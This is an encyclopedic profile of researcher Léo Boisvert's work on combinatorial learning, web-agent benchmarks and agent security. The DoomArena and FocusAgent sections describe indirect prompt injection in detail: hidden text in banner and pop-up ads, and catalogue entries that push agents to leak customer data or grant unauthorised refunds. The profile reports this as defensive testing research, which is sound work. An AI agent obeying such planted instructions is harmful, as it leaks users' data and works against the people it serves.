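# Léo Boisvert: research on web agents and the security of AI agents

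## Education, career and early research on combinatorial problems

Léo Boisvert is a doctoral student in computer engineering at Polytechnique Montréal and Mila, Montreal's AI research institute, and a visiting researcher at ServiceNow Research, the research arm of a company that sells workplace software. Boisvert's recent work is about the security of AI agents, which are language models that can act on a computer as well as write text. Boisvert's papers from 2024 measured how well such agents use a web browser. Boisvert's earlier master's research was about combinatorial problems, such as finding the shortest tour through forty cities, which have a finite number of possible answers but far too many to try one by one.

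### From mining technology to a doctorate

Boisvert worked in industry before moving into research. In *Léo Boisvert*, a short first-person profile from ServiceNow AI Research, Boisvert describes working for two years as a data scientist at a mining technology company, moving into management, and then realising it was time to "return to the technical side of things". Boisvert does not name the company or give the years.

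Boisvert returned to university for a master's at Polytechnique Montréal under Quentin Cappart, studying graph neural networks (networks that take a graph as input) for combinatorial problems. Érudit's catalogue *Thèses et mémoires publiés en 2024* lists the thesis as *Vers une représentation générique des problèmes combinatoires à des fins d'apprentissage*, roughly "towards a generic representation of combinatorial problems for learning".

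Cappart is an associate professor who earned a doctorate at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium in 2017 and came to Montreal as a postdoctoral fellow in 2018, according to Polytechnique Montréal's *Quentin Cappart*. He leads CORAIL, a research group he founded with the mathematician Louis-Martin Rousseau. His main interest, according to Mila's *Portrait of Quentin Cappart*, is combining machine learning with the search procedures that solve combinatorial problems, and Boisvert's master's topic falls squarely within that area.

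Boisvert's doctoral research moved away from combinatorial problems. CORAIL's *Group members* dates the end of the master's and the start of the PhD to 2024, and lists "Reasoning with Large Language Models" as the doctoral project and Cappart and Alexandre Drouin as supervisors. Cappart's *Team* list gives the same dates and supervisors. Drouin was the lead author of the 2024 paper that introduced BrowserGym, a software environment for testing agents in a web browser, so he came from the field that Boisvert was entering.

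Public descriptions of Boisvert's status differ. The ServiceNow profile lists the master's as still in progress, although its publication list runs to 2026. Mila's directory entry, *Léo Boisvert*, lists a PhD at Polytechnique and includes a paper on removing backdoors from agents that is missing from the ServiceNow list. *Doom Arena* (2025), the University of British Columbia's notice of an October 2025 talk, describes Boisvert as a PhD candidate. The doctorate is clearly the newer information. The ServiceNow text is out of date, but it shows that the visiting post overlapped with the master's and so began no later than 2024.

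### Talks and public appearances

The talk took place online on 27 October 2025. Boisvert had an hour to present DoomArena, a framework for testing AI agents against attacks, to an audience invited by the Digital Research Alliance of Canada. The UBC notice also credits Boisvert with a column on Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster, but omits the name of the programme. No episodes of the column or interviews with Boisvert about AI risk or policy appear to be available online.

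As a master's student, Boisvert took part in a Polytechnique Montréal contest in which students explain their thesis in three minutes, in language their families could follow. Boisvert's presentation was titled "Learn to Optimize". In *Léo Boisvert*, an undated set of questions and answers from Polytechnique Montréal for contest participants, Boisvert called the research "abstract and quite obscure" and, when asked for three key words to define it, answered "(Practically) Useless, but fun!" Boisvert also recommended opening with an analogy from the real world.

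### One graph for every combinatorial problem

A combinatorial problem consists of a set of variables *X*, a domain *D(X)* of values that each variable may take, a set of constraints *C* and, usually, an objective *O* to maximise or minimise. Fast solvers rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that experts write by hand for one kind of problem. A neural network might learn such rules from examples instead, but someone must first convert the problem into an input that the network can process. This input is usually a graph, which consists of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges).

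Boisvert, Verhaeghe and Cappart explained in *Towards a Generic Representation of Combinatorial Problems for Learning-Based Approaches* (2024) that researchers have mostly used a different graph to represent each problem. NeuroSAT, for instance, is a network for Boolean satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Its graph represents logical formulas rather than cities and distances, so the travelling salesperson problem needs a new graph, a new architecture and a new round of training.

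Others had tried to develop a general graph representation of combinatorial problems. In 2019 Gasse and colleagues linked variables to the constraints they appear in, but this works only for binary mixed-integer programs, which are built from linear formulas and yes-or-no variables. Chalumeau and colleagues added vertices for values in 2021, but had to retrain their model whenever the number of variables changed. Marty and colleagues, including Cappart, came closest in 2023 with a graph that had three types of vertex (variables, values and constraints). It could in theory represent any problem, but it lost information. For example, if 3x₁ < 4x₂ and 2x₁ ≤ 5x₂ are both labelled "inequality", their coefficients disappear, but if each gets its own label, the graph doesn't show that they are the same kind of constraint. Under the first scheme, two different problems can produce the same graph,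 and no amount of training will let a model distinguish them.

Boisvert and colleagues therefore wanted an *injective* encoding, one in which no two problem instances share a graph. Their method resembles what a compiler does with a line of code: it splits each constraint into elementary operations, arranged as an abstract syntax tree. The graph has five types of vertex:

- A **value** vertex stands for a constant, such as the number 2. Each value has only one vertex, however often it occurs.
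- A **variable** vertex has an edge to every value in the variable's domain.
- A **constraint** vertex carries a label for the kind of constraint, for example an inequality.
- An **operator** vertex appears each time an operation modifies a variable, and stores the operation along with any number it uses.
- The single **model** vertex has edges to all the constraints and to the variables in the objective. It holds facts about the whole instance, such as whether to maximise or minimise.

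The paper's running example is to maximise x₁ subject to 3x₁ ≤ 4x₂, where x₁ is 1 or 2, x₂ is 2 or 3, and a "table" constraint permits only the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3). The solution is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3. The graph starts with value vertices for 1, 2 and 3 and variable vertices for x₁ and x₂, with an edge from each variable to each value it can take.

The graph then encodes the inequality 3x₁ ≤ 4x₂. A multiplication vertex storing 3 attaches to x₁, and another storing 4 attaches to x₂. The first connects to a "left-hand side" vertex, the second to a "right-hand side" vertex, and both side vertices connect to the constraint vertex for ≤. The side vertices distinguish 3x₁ ≤ 4x₂ from 3x₁ ≥ 4x₂. Changing the constraint to 2x₁ ≤ 5x₂ would alter only the two stored numbers, so the graph keeps the coefficients and still shows that both constraints are inequalities.

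The table constraint has a similar structure, with a part for each permitted pair, and the model vertex connects to both constraints and to x₁. A program builds these graphs from files in XCSP3, a standard format for constraint problems. Each kind of constraint needs its own parser, and the team wrote parsers for every kind in the smaller-solver track of the format's 2023 competition.

### How the network reads the graph, and how well

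The network works by message passing. Every vertex *v* begins with a vector *h* that holds its labels and numbers, and in each round *i* it receives a message from its neighbours:

$$\mu_{t_1,v}^{[i]} = \bigoplus_{t_2} \mathrm{MLP}_{t_1,t_2}\Big(\sum_{u \in N_{t_2}(v)} h_{t_2,u}^{[i-1]}\Big)$$

Here *t₁* is the type of *v*. For each type *t₂*, the network adds up the vectors of the neighbours of that type and passes the sum through a small network (the MLP) reserved for that pair of types. The ⊕ sign means that the results are joined end to end. An LSTM, which keeps a memory from one round to the next, converts the message into the vertex's new vector. After the last round, every vertex outputs a number. The network averages these numbers and maps the average to a value between 0 and 1, which is its estimated probability that the answer is yes.

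The network predicts whether a solution exists, in most cases one that meets a given target, but does not produce the solution itself. Boisvert and colleagues trained it separately on satisfiability, the travelling salesperson problem, graph colouring (whether *k* colours are enough to give neighbours different colours) and knapsack (how much value fits under a weight limit). The instances came in near-identical pairs, one solvable and one not. For the travelling salesperson problem, an exact solver found the cost *C\** of the best tour, and the two instances had the same cities but different targets, one 2% above *C\** and the other 2% below. Paired satisfiability formulas differed only in the negation of a variable in one place. Training sets ranged from 140,000 instances for colouring to 3.98 million for satisfiability.

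| Share of correct answers | Satisfiability | Travelling salesperson | Graph colouring | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised network for each problem | 94.3% | 96.3% | 77.0% | 98.8% |
| Three-type graph of Marty and colleagues | 50.0% | 50.0% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| Five-type graph of Boisvert and colleagues | 94.4% | 91.4% or 84.5% | 84.4% | 97.9% |

For the middle row, Boisvert and colleagues fed the older graph into their own network, so the last two rows differ only in the encoding. The 50% score is no better than chance on paired data. They attribute the failure to lost structure in complex constraints. The design of the pairs suggests why the score fell to chance. If a graph omits the negation sign or the target cost, the two members of a pair become the same graph, and the network can only guess. The older graph did just as well on colouring, where all constraints have the form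 x₁ ≠ x₂ and there is little structure to lose.

The results against the specialised networks are more mixed. The 0.1-point lead on satisfiability is a tie, since it is smaller than the sampling noise on a validation set of 20,000 formulas. The generic network does slightly worse on knapsack and clearly better on colouring. On the travelling salesperson problem, the paper describes its 91.4% as close to the specialised network's 96.3%, which is generous, as the generic network makes more than twice as many mistakes.

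That problem also has two scores because it can be formulated with either table constraints, which list permitted combinations, or "element" constraints, which look up a distance by its position in a list. For 40 cities, the table version produces a graph with 5,661 vertices and 28,322 edges, while the element version produces one with 1,841 vertices and 13,042 edges. The smaller graph is easier to learn from. Although the encoding accepts any problem, a person still has to choose a good formulation, which here made a seven-point difference in accuracy.

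The team also tested the networks, without retraining, on instances with 60, 80 and 100 variables, which were larger than those in training. The generic network generalised better than the specialised ones on satisfiability and the travelling salesperson problem, while the specialised network for knapsack generalised strongly.

Boisvert and colleagues presented the work in Uppsala in May 2024, at CPAIOR, a conference on constraint programming, AI and operations research. They acknowledged that training took prohibitively long (up to four days on one graphics processor) even for small instances, and that the network was not yet part of a real solver. "Generic" describes only the graph and the architecture. Each problem still needed its own network, trained on a very large set of instances with known answers. They left open whether a network trained on the travelling salesperson problem would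 be of any use on a close relative, such as the version with delivery windows.

Boisvert wrote a second paper, *Learning and fine-tuning a generic value-selection heuristic inside a constraint programming solver*, with a larger group from Cappart's circle. The CSAuthors bibliography *Léo Boisvert* lists it in the journal *Constraints*, dated December 2024. The paper trains a graph neural network by trial and error to choose which value a solver should try next for a variable. On four graph problems, the network was competitive with two well-known general-purpose heuristics and came close to the best solutions without much backtracking, according to the abstract on Mila's page. A network already trained on one class of problem could also learn another class faster.

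### Agents, benchmarks and fine-tuning

By then Boisvert was already publishing on AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly observe an environment, choose an action and see the result. A web agent does this through a browser, by clicking, typing and reading pages. If asked to order a laptop from a company catalogue, it would have to find the right page, fill in the form and submit it. Each click would bring up a new page to read, and an early mistake could spoil all the later steps.

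Researchers compare such systems using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic checks. The satisfiability formulas above could serve as one, and checking them is trivial because each has a yes-or-no answer. Checking a web agent is harder because a program has to establish whether the laptop is really on order, regardless of what the agent reports. WorkArena++, a benchmark of office tasks that Boisvert co-wrote in 2024, requires this harder kind of check.

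Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data. In the solver paper, fine-tuning adapted a network from one class of problem to another. For web agents, the data are often traces, which record what an agent saw and did at each step. A cheap model can learn from traces in which a stronger model completed the task.

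## Measuring and training web agents at ServiceNow Research, 2024 to 2025

At ServiceNow Research, Boisvert joined a Montreal group that develops benchmarks for web agents, software to run them, and methods for training better ones. According to ServiceNow's page for the 2024 study *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, the group's senior members include Nicolas Chapados, vice-president of research; Alexandre Drouin, head of AI frontier research; and Alexandre Lacoste, a research lead.

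Boisvert wrote six papers with the group on building and testing web agents. Boisvert and Megh Thakkar were equal first authors of one of them, WorkArena++. Lacoste co-wrote all six papers, and Chapados and Drouin co-wrote four: the two WorkArena benchmarks, the BrowserGym ecosystem paper and the fine-tuning study. Drouin also supervises Boisvert's doctorate jointly with Cappart.

### One step of a web agent

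Boisvert's slides for *WorkArena++* (2024), from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, give a minimal example in which the task is to enter the name "Enola" in a text field and press Submit. A program sends a language model the task, the text of the web page and a list of allowed actions, such as filling in a field or clicking an element. Every element on the page has an identifier. The model returns two actions, which are to put "Enola" in element 14 and then click element 15. The program carries them out in a browser and includes the text of the resulting page in the next prompt.

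Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024) found in *WorkArena* that the HTML of a ServiceNow page runs from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), even after basic cleaning. Agents therefore usually read the accessibility tree, an outline of the page's buttons, links and text that screen readers also use. It is about a tenth as long as the HTML. If an action fails, perhaps because a menu covers the button, the next prompt includes the error message so that the model can try something else.

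### WorkArena: 33 basic tasks

Earlier benchmarks used toy pages or copies of shopping sites and forums. WorkArena, which the group presented at the ICML conference in 2024, uses the real ServiceNow platform, where employees of more than 7,000 companies handle work such as IT requests and personnel matters. Its 33 tasks are basic steps in that work: sorting or filtering a list, filling in a form, ordering from a catalogue, looking up a fact, reading a chart and finding the right menu. Changing the names and values in these tasks produces 19,912 variants.

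Each task comes with two programs. The *oracle* is a hand-written script that completes the task, which proves the task can be done. The *validator* checks the agent's work. For a laptop order, it queries the company database for a request with the right model, quantity and options.

OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 42.7% of the tasks, while Meta's Llama 3 completed 17.9% and the older GPT-3.5 completed 6.1%. GPT-4o completed 77.8% of the catalogue-order tasks but none of the list-filtering tasks, which require opening a hidden menu and adding conditions one by one. The agents had at most 15 steps, and some tasks can take more, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

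Giving the models more information often made no difference. GPT-4o scored about the same with screenshots (41.8%) as without them. Written reasoning mattered much more. Llama 3's score fell from 20.0% to 8.5% when Drouin and colleagues made it choose actions without first reasoning in text.

### WorkArena++: whole workflows

Office work usually involves several of these actions in sequence. To set up a new employee, for example, someone creates a user account, orders a laptop and then assigns the laptop to that user. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) contains 341 such workflows, each at two levels of difficulty, for a total of 682 tasks.

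One workflow is about cleaning up duplicate expense records. At the explicit level, the agent receives these steps in the chat:

1. Go to the "Expense Lines" module.
2. Filter the list for entries whose description contains a certain code.
3. Delete the entries with duplicate descriptions, keeping only one.

The instructions don't explain how to find the module or build the filter. At the ticket level, the chat message is just "Please complete the following task." The browser shows a ticket that refers to the company's expense rules, which are in an article elsewhere on the platform. The agent has to read the ticket, find the article, remember the rules and work out the same three steps itself.

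Since a workflow is a chain of simpler tasks, the team could chain the oracles and validators too. At the end of a run, the combined validator checks the database and the open page and returns 1 or 0. The combined oracle can also produce thousands of correct traces for training. Each run uses a new user account, which the program deletes afterwards, so one agent's changes to the display don't affect the next agent.

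The largest group of tasks, 156 of the 341 workflows, requires decisions based on data. In one task, the agent has to choose the investments with the best return within a budget. This is a small knapsack problem, one of the four kinds of problem in Boisvert's master's research. Another 52 workflows are deliberately impossible. For example, a request might mention a form field that doesn't exist. The agent has to declare the task infeasible and, in some versions, name the missing field.

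The models of mid-2024 failed almost all the tasks. GPT-4o completed 3.0% of the explicit tasks, or 3.8% with screenshots, and no ticket tasks. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, completed none at either level. Llama 3 was at a disadvantage because it could take in only 8,000 tokens, so the program had to cut off the end of long pages.

People found the tasks easy. Fifteen unpaid volunteers, most of whom barely knew the platform, watched a 15-minute video and explored for another 15 minutes. They then split 98 tasks among themselves and completed 93.9% at each level. On the same tasks, GPT-4o completed 2.1% at the explicit level and none at the ticket level. The gap is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

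Boisvert and colleagues read the traces of GPT-4o and Llama 3 to see what had gone wrong. The agents usually reached the right page, but sometimes misread the values on it or failed to open a tab that held the information they needed. Some tried to click buttons that would have been convenient but did not exist. Others repeated an action that had changed nothing, or continued as if a failed step had worked.

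### BrowserGym and AgentLab

By late 2024 there were many benchmarks for web agents, most with their own code, and comparing an agent across several of them took a lot of work. BrowserGym, which first appeared with WorkArena, is a common interface for such benchmarks. A benchmark's designer writes one function that sets up a task and another that checks it, and any agent written for BrowserGym can then attempt the task. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) extended the interface to six benchmarks. Boisvert was a core contributor to the paper, which later appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

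The paper also introduced AgentLab, a set of tools for running experiments on BrowserGym. It can run about 20 tasks at once on a laptop and restarts those that crash. A viewer shows what the agent received, wrote and did at each step. The same experiment may give a different result a month later, because websites change and companies sometimes update a model without announcing it. AgentLab therefore records software versions and past scores.

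The team tried out the system by running six models with the same agent design. The table gives the percentage of tasks that four of them completed. The other two were the smaller GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1-mini | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | Toy pages | 69.8 | 63.8 | 67.8 | 64.6 |
| WorkArena | Basic office tasks | 56.4 | 45.5 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
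| WorkArena++, explicit | Workflows with steps given | 39.1 | 8.5 | 14.9 | 7.2 |
| WorkArena++, ticket | Workflows without steps | 0.4 | not run | not run | not run |
| WebArena | Copies of everyday websites | 36.2 | 31.4 | 28.6 | 24.0 |
| VisualWebArena | Tasks that depend on images | 21.0 | 26.7 | not run | not run |
| WebLINX | Next action in recorded human sessions | 13.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.9 |
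| AssistantBench | Searches on the open web | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did especially well on the explicit workflows, where the best score five months earlier had been 3.8%. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues suggest this may be because Anthropic trained it specifically for computer use. A newer version of GPT-4o also more than doubled the model's earlier score. Its reasoning may have improved, or its training data may have included material from the public benchmark, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

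Claude's 0.4% at the ticket level comes from solving one task out of 235. The paper lists zeros for the other models at that level, but the team did not run them, partly to save money. Claude's run on the 235 explicit tasks alone cost about $299 and averaged 34 steps per task.

### Why better imitation did not make a better agent

One way to cut costs is to train a small model on the traces of a larger one. Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues, with Boisvert as third author, tried this in *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters, on traces from two larger "expert" models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 2. The team ran the experts on WorkArena and kept only the traces in which they succeeded. It shortened the prompts to fit the small model and discarded any that had lost essential information, such as the identifier of the button to click. The resulting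 dataset held 32,000 successful episodes and 140 million tokens.

Fine-tuning had limited success. A student model trained only on traces with written reasoning scored nearly 15 points higher than the original model and almost 5 points higher than one trained on the next best choice of data.

Caccia and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, and tracked how much probability the student gave to the expert's actions, a standard measure of imitation. Oddly, on new variants of familiar tasks, the learning rate that produced the worst imitator also produced the best agent. On unfamiliar tasks, several students predicted the expert's actions about equally well, but one of them had lost almost all ability to complete tasks.

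The team looked at that student's traces at three points in training. It performed best after 5,120 examples. After 10,240, it completed only one task, probably by luck, and had largely stopped writing out its reasoning. In one type of task, it always clicked element "a324" first, whatever was on the page. That identifier came from the prompt, where it was used to illustrate the answer format.

Caccia and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is *off-policy bias*. The traces contain only pages that the expert reached, so when a mistake takes the student to any other page, it has no example to follow and its errors accumulate. The second is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a narrow set of data erases skills the model already had, in this case reasoning. Forgetting fits the "a324" clicks better, because they came at the first step, before the student had made any mistake.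 Caccia and colleagues did not test the explanations separately, and they averaged only two training runs per experiment.

*AgentMerge* (Thakkar, Boisvert and colleagues, 2024) aimed to reduce forgetting by merging models, which means combining the parameters of two models into one. The merged model was meant to keep both the skills from agent training and the ability to follow general instructions. The team reported that merged models showed less forgetting and generalised better. Boisvert was second author.

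Reinforcement learning addresses off-policy bias more directly, because the model learns from its own successes and failures on the pages its actions lead to. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, a later study that is not one of Boisvert's papers, used imitation first and then reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 1,370 training configurations. The combination beat either method alone on WorkArena and MiniWoB++, according to an abstract on Mila's *Santhoshi Ravichandran* page. On MiniWoB++ it matched the best result of pure imitation with 55% of the computing power.

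Several generations of models have followed those in the table above, and by 2026 even small models could beat them. One with nine billion parameters, fine-tuned on 3,000 tasks with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the teacher, completed 41.5% of WebArena's tasks. That is more than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed under the same protocol, but people complete 78%. Because the training tasks came from WebArena's own sites, this score is weaker evidence of general skill than the model's 18.2-point gain on the basic tasks of WorkArena, a platform it had never trained on.

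Fine-tuned agents are still weak at generalising. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) notes that fine-tuning helps most when the test tasks resemble the training tasks. Reinforcement learning is expensive, and the model usually gets only a pass or fail at the end of a long task, with no indication of which step went wrong.

### FocusAgent: shorter pages and fewer injections

Another way to cut costs is to show the agent less of each page. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a second, cheap language model, the *retriever*. The retriever receives the goal and the page with every line numbered, and returns the ranges of lines that seem useful. A program deletes the rest, leaves a note of how many lines are missing, and passes the shortened page to the main model. Boisvert was fifth of ten authors.

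With GPT-4.1 as the main model and GPT-5-mini as the retriever, this removed 61% of the page text on WorkArena. The total cost of the run fell 31%, from $55.60 to $38.10. Cost fell less than the amount of text because the retriever still has to read the full page. The success rate barely changed, going from 53.6% to 53.2%. On WebArena, the success rate rose from 36.5% to 39.6% and the cost fell 22%.

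Results varied with the main model. With a weaker retriever, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost four to five points on both benchmarks, often because the shortened page left out something it needed. Qwen3-235B, a weaker open model, improved from 27.0% to as much as 38.2% on WorkArena.

Plain keyword search did just as well as FocusAgent in one setting. With the page cut into chunks of 400 tokens, it reached 53.3% on WorkArena for $34.30, less than FocusAgent cost, but its score dropped to 45.8% with chunks of 200. The advantage of FocusAgent's retriever is that it doesn't require finding the right chunk size.

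Trimming also removes some attacks. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in material that an agent reads, and the agent obeys it as if it were an instruction. Kerboua and colleagues tested this on 114 WebArena tasks, using banner and pop-up attacks from DoomArena, the security framework that Boisvert and others had connected to BrowserGym. They added an attack of their own that replaces the user's goal with a similar one, to make the planted text harder for the retriever to spot. The defended agent had both the retriever and a written warning about attacks. These are the results with GPT-4.1:

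| Attack | Attack success, ordinary agent | Attack success, defended agent | Task success, ordinary agent | Task success, defended agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Banner | 32.4% | 0.9% | 34.8% | 42.1% |
| Pop-up | 90.4% | 1.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Similar goal | 66.4% | 0.9% | 5.3% | 47.4% |

Most of the protection came from the trimming. With the warning alone, pop-up attacks still succeeded 73.4% of the time. A guardrail model, which screens what the agent reads and halts it when it detects an attack, blocked every attack but reduced task success to zero. With the retriever, the agent could keep working, and it retained nearly all of its normal performance against the similar-goal attack. The defence is incomplete because the retriever still reads the planted text, and an attacker could write instructions aimed at it.

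Pop-ups remained a problem even when the attack failed. The planted text was inside the button that closes the pop-up, so the retriever removed the button along with the attack. The pop-up stayed open and blocked everything behind it, and the agent completed only 2% of its tasks. Kerboua and colleagues suggest removing only the planted text and keeping the button.

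## DoomArena: testing AI agents under attack, 2025

WorkArena and the other benchmarks for web agents assume that every page and person the agent deals with is honest, whereas DoomArena adds an attacker. Boisvert and eleven co-authors released the software in April 2025. ServiceNow AI Research's *AI Security* lists a workshop version of the paper at ICML and the full paper at the Conference on Language Modeling, both that year.

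*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) has six joint primary authors: Boisvert, Mihir Bansal, Chandra Kiran Reddy Evuru, Gabriel Huang, Abhay Puri and Avinandan Bose. The senior authors include Drouin and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, who founded the AI security team at ServiceNow Research. Dvijotham now leads work on secure agents at Google DeepMind, according to *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*, a profile published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS also says his research led to the framework that ServiceNow uses for AI security testing. It doesn't name the framework, but it is probably DoomArena.

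### Attackers and what they can touch

A *threat model* describes who the attacker is, what they can access and what they want. If an airline's booking agent reads only the airline's own database, the attacker may be a customer who lies to it. If a shopping agent has an honest user, the attacker may be a stranger who wrote one of the product descriptions it reads. An agent can be safe against one of these attackers and not the other.

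Prompt injection, the kind of attack that FocusAgent tries to trim away, is possible because agents read text written by strangers. Language models are prone to it because they receive the user's request and the web page's contents as one long text, and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from the rest of the text. Researchers call the injection *indirect* when the user is honest and the planted text arrives through a page, an email or a database.

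The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches their goal. It needs to be read alongside the task success rate, because an agent can resist every attack by doing nothing. A common defence is a guardrail model that screens what the agent reads or does.

### A framework, not a benchmark

Many earlier safety tests for agents were fixed lists of harmful requests. AgentHarm, for example, has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud. These lists can test whether an agent refuses a harmful request, but not what happens when it comes across a hostile page partway through a legitimate task.

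AgentDojo, a 2024 framework for testing agents that use tools such as email and banking software, lets researchers add their own attacks. Boisvert and colleagues object that it works only with tasks written inside AgentDojo. Developers usually measure their agents on other benchmarks, such as WebArena. DoomArena attaches to those benchmarks, so developers can measure an agent's ordinary score and its score under attack on the same tasks.

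The team describes DoomArena as a framework, not a benchmark. It supplies parts for building security tests and has no single score, so two groups can both report results "on DoomArena" after using quite different attackers.

Boisvert and colleagues compare DoomArena with six other tools on six features, and only DoomArena has all six. They chose the features, so the comparison mostly restates their design goals. AgentDojo lacks two of the features, the ability to attach to outside benchmarks and support for several threat models. The paper's chart of rising AI vulnerabilities, meant to show why tests must keep changing, is weak evidence because the team had Claude compile it, largely from security companies' websites and trade news, and the 2025 value is a straight-line extrapolation.

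### One test from start to finish

In one task from τ-bench, a customer of an online shop wants to exchange an item. τ-bench is a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and looks things up with tools. The benchmark also checks whether the agent handled the request correctly.

The tester marks the product catalogue as the *attackable component*, so the attacker can alter only what the catalogue returns. The *attack* is a program that produces the planted text, which here is meant to make the agent give the customer's name and ZIP code to the catalogue. A *success filter* checks whether those details leaked. It runs separately from τ-bench's own check, because an agent can serve the customer well and still leak the data. Boisvert and colleagues use *stealth rate* for the share of trials where both happen.

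The *gateway* is a wrapper that connects all this to τ-bench. Environments like τ-bench have one function that starts a task and another that carries out the agent's action and returns the result. The gateway replaces both with versions that insert the planted text before the agent sees the result. The agent's code stays the same. The tester can make the customer the attacker instead by changing the settings for the component, the attack and the filter. An attack written for τ-bench can also run on web pages through the gateway for BrowserGym.

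An attack can use fixed text or text that a language model generates in response to the conversation. The team built a general attacker that uses a language model. Its settings include a style of persuasion, the harm to cause, a list of the agent's tools, and examples of earlier attempts that worked or failed.

### Dishonest customers and poisoned catalogues

The τ-bench study covered 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, with three trials of each. In the airline tasks, the attacker was a customer seeking unauthorised compensation or upgrades. In the retail tasks, the attack came through the shop's catalogue and was aimed at obtaining personal data. Another retail test combined attacks from the customer and the catalogue.

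The team ran every test with and without a guardrail, GPT-4o acting as a judge. When the judge detects an attack, the agent stops and the task counts as failed. Each table cell shows the percentage without the judge, then with it.

| Attacker | Agent's model | Attack success | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer (airline) | GPT-4o | 29.3 → 22.7 | 47.3 → 33.3 | 32.0 → 30.0 |
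| Customer (airline) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 → 0.7 | 44.0 → 43.3 | 39.3 → 40.0 |
| Catalogue (shop) | GPT-4o | 34.8 → 8.7 | 51.3 → 48.1 | 39.1 → 29.6 |
| Catalogue (shop) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1 → 11.3 | 67.2 → 66.1 | 48.4 → 27.2 |
| Both (shop) | GPT-4o | 70.8 → 28.2 | 43.4 → 48.8 | 16.9 → 11.5 |
| Both (shop) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.5 → 20.6 | 64.1 → 63.2 | 12.6 → 3.1 |

The figures for defended GPT-4o in the shop come from the paper's appendix because the main results table appears to list the values for the smaller GPT-4o mini by mistake. For the catalogue attack, the table gives 2.0% attack success and 15.9% ordinary task success, exactly the appendix's numbers for GPT-4o mini. Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues repeat the wrong values on the project's website. These values make the judge look safer and far more disruptive than it was.

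Boisvert and colleagues conclude that no agent is best under every threat model. The airline result is solid, with attacks succeeding against GPT-4o about eleven times as often as against Claude. In the shop tasks, the order reversed, but the 4.3-point gap is only about five tasks out of 115 and could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that Claude's large advantage disappeared, which is still a useful warning for anyone choosing a model based on one security score.

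The paper illustrates the importance of the threat model with Claude's jump from 2.7% to 39.1% when the attacker changes from the customer to the catalogue. A caption attributes both figures to the airline tasks, but the 39.1% comes from the shop tasks. A clean comparison would change only the attacker, but here the tasks, the attacker's goal and the agent's design changed too.

The catalogue attack worked on GPT-4o mini only 17.4% of the time, half the rate for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o mini also completed just 19.7% of the shop tasks without any attack. Some of its apparent security may come from its inability to do the tasks, since an agent that fails early has fewer chances to leak anything.

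### Do attacks reinforce each other?

DoomArena also reports that attacks often work better in combination. On τ-bench, the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o doubled when both the customer and the catalogue were hostile, while the rate for Claude rose only from 39.1% to 39.5%.

The combined rows also count only trials in which the conditions for both attacks arose, while the single-attack rows count all trials. If the agent never opens the catalogue, the trial counts as a failure when the catalogue attack is used alone but is excluded from the combined figure. This could raise the combined rate even if neither attack makes the other more effective. The results table has no row for a dishonest customer alone in the shop, so the customer's contribution is unclear.

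Boisvert and colleagues also sorted the combined trials by what the customer wanted. The data leak and the unauthorised refund succeeded together more often when the customer wanted to cancel an order, and both failed more often when the customer wanted to return a product. They suggest that each attack makes the other more likely to succeed in cancellations and less likely to succeed in returns. Alternatively, cancellations may just be easier to attack by either route.

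In the web study, which has better evidence, the user and the agent are both honest, and the attacker buys advertising space on a page. A banner contains the attacker's text in its description for screen readers, and a pop-up contains it in hidden page content. A person sees an ordinary advertisement, but the agents in this study read the page's accessibility tree, which includes the hidden text. An attack succeeds if the agent opens the attacker's web address, even if the agent sends no page data, although the address can carry information from the page.

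The tests used two parts of WebArena: a copy of Reddit with 114 tasks and an online shop with 192. The table shows attack success rates without a defence.

| Attack | GPT-4o, Reddit | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Reddit | GPT-4o, shop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | 80.7% | 60.5% | 35.4% | 40.6% |
| Pop-up | 97.4% | 88.5% | 92.7% | 42.7% |
| Both | 98.2% | 96.4% | 92.2% | 97.4% |

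On Reddit, the pop-ups alone already succeeded almost every time, so adding the second attack could make little difference. In the shop, each attack alone succeeded against Claude about 40% of the time, and the two together succeeded 97.4% of the time. If the attacks worked independently, at least one would succeed in about 66% of tasks, so they were more effective together than their separate rates would predict. GPT-4o showed no such effect in the shop, where pop-ups alone already worked 92.7% of the time.

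On Reddit, Claude also resisted each attack more often than GPT-4o and completed more of the ordinary tasks (26.3% against 21.2%). The claim that no agent is best everywhere still holds, but only because of results from other settings.

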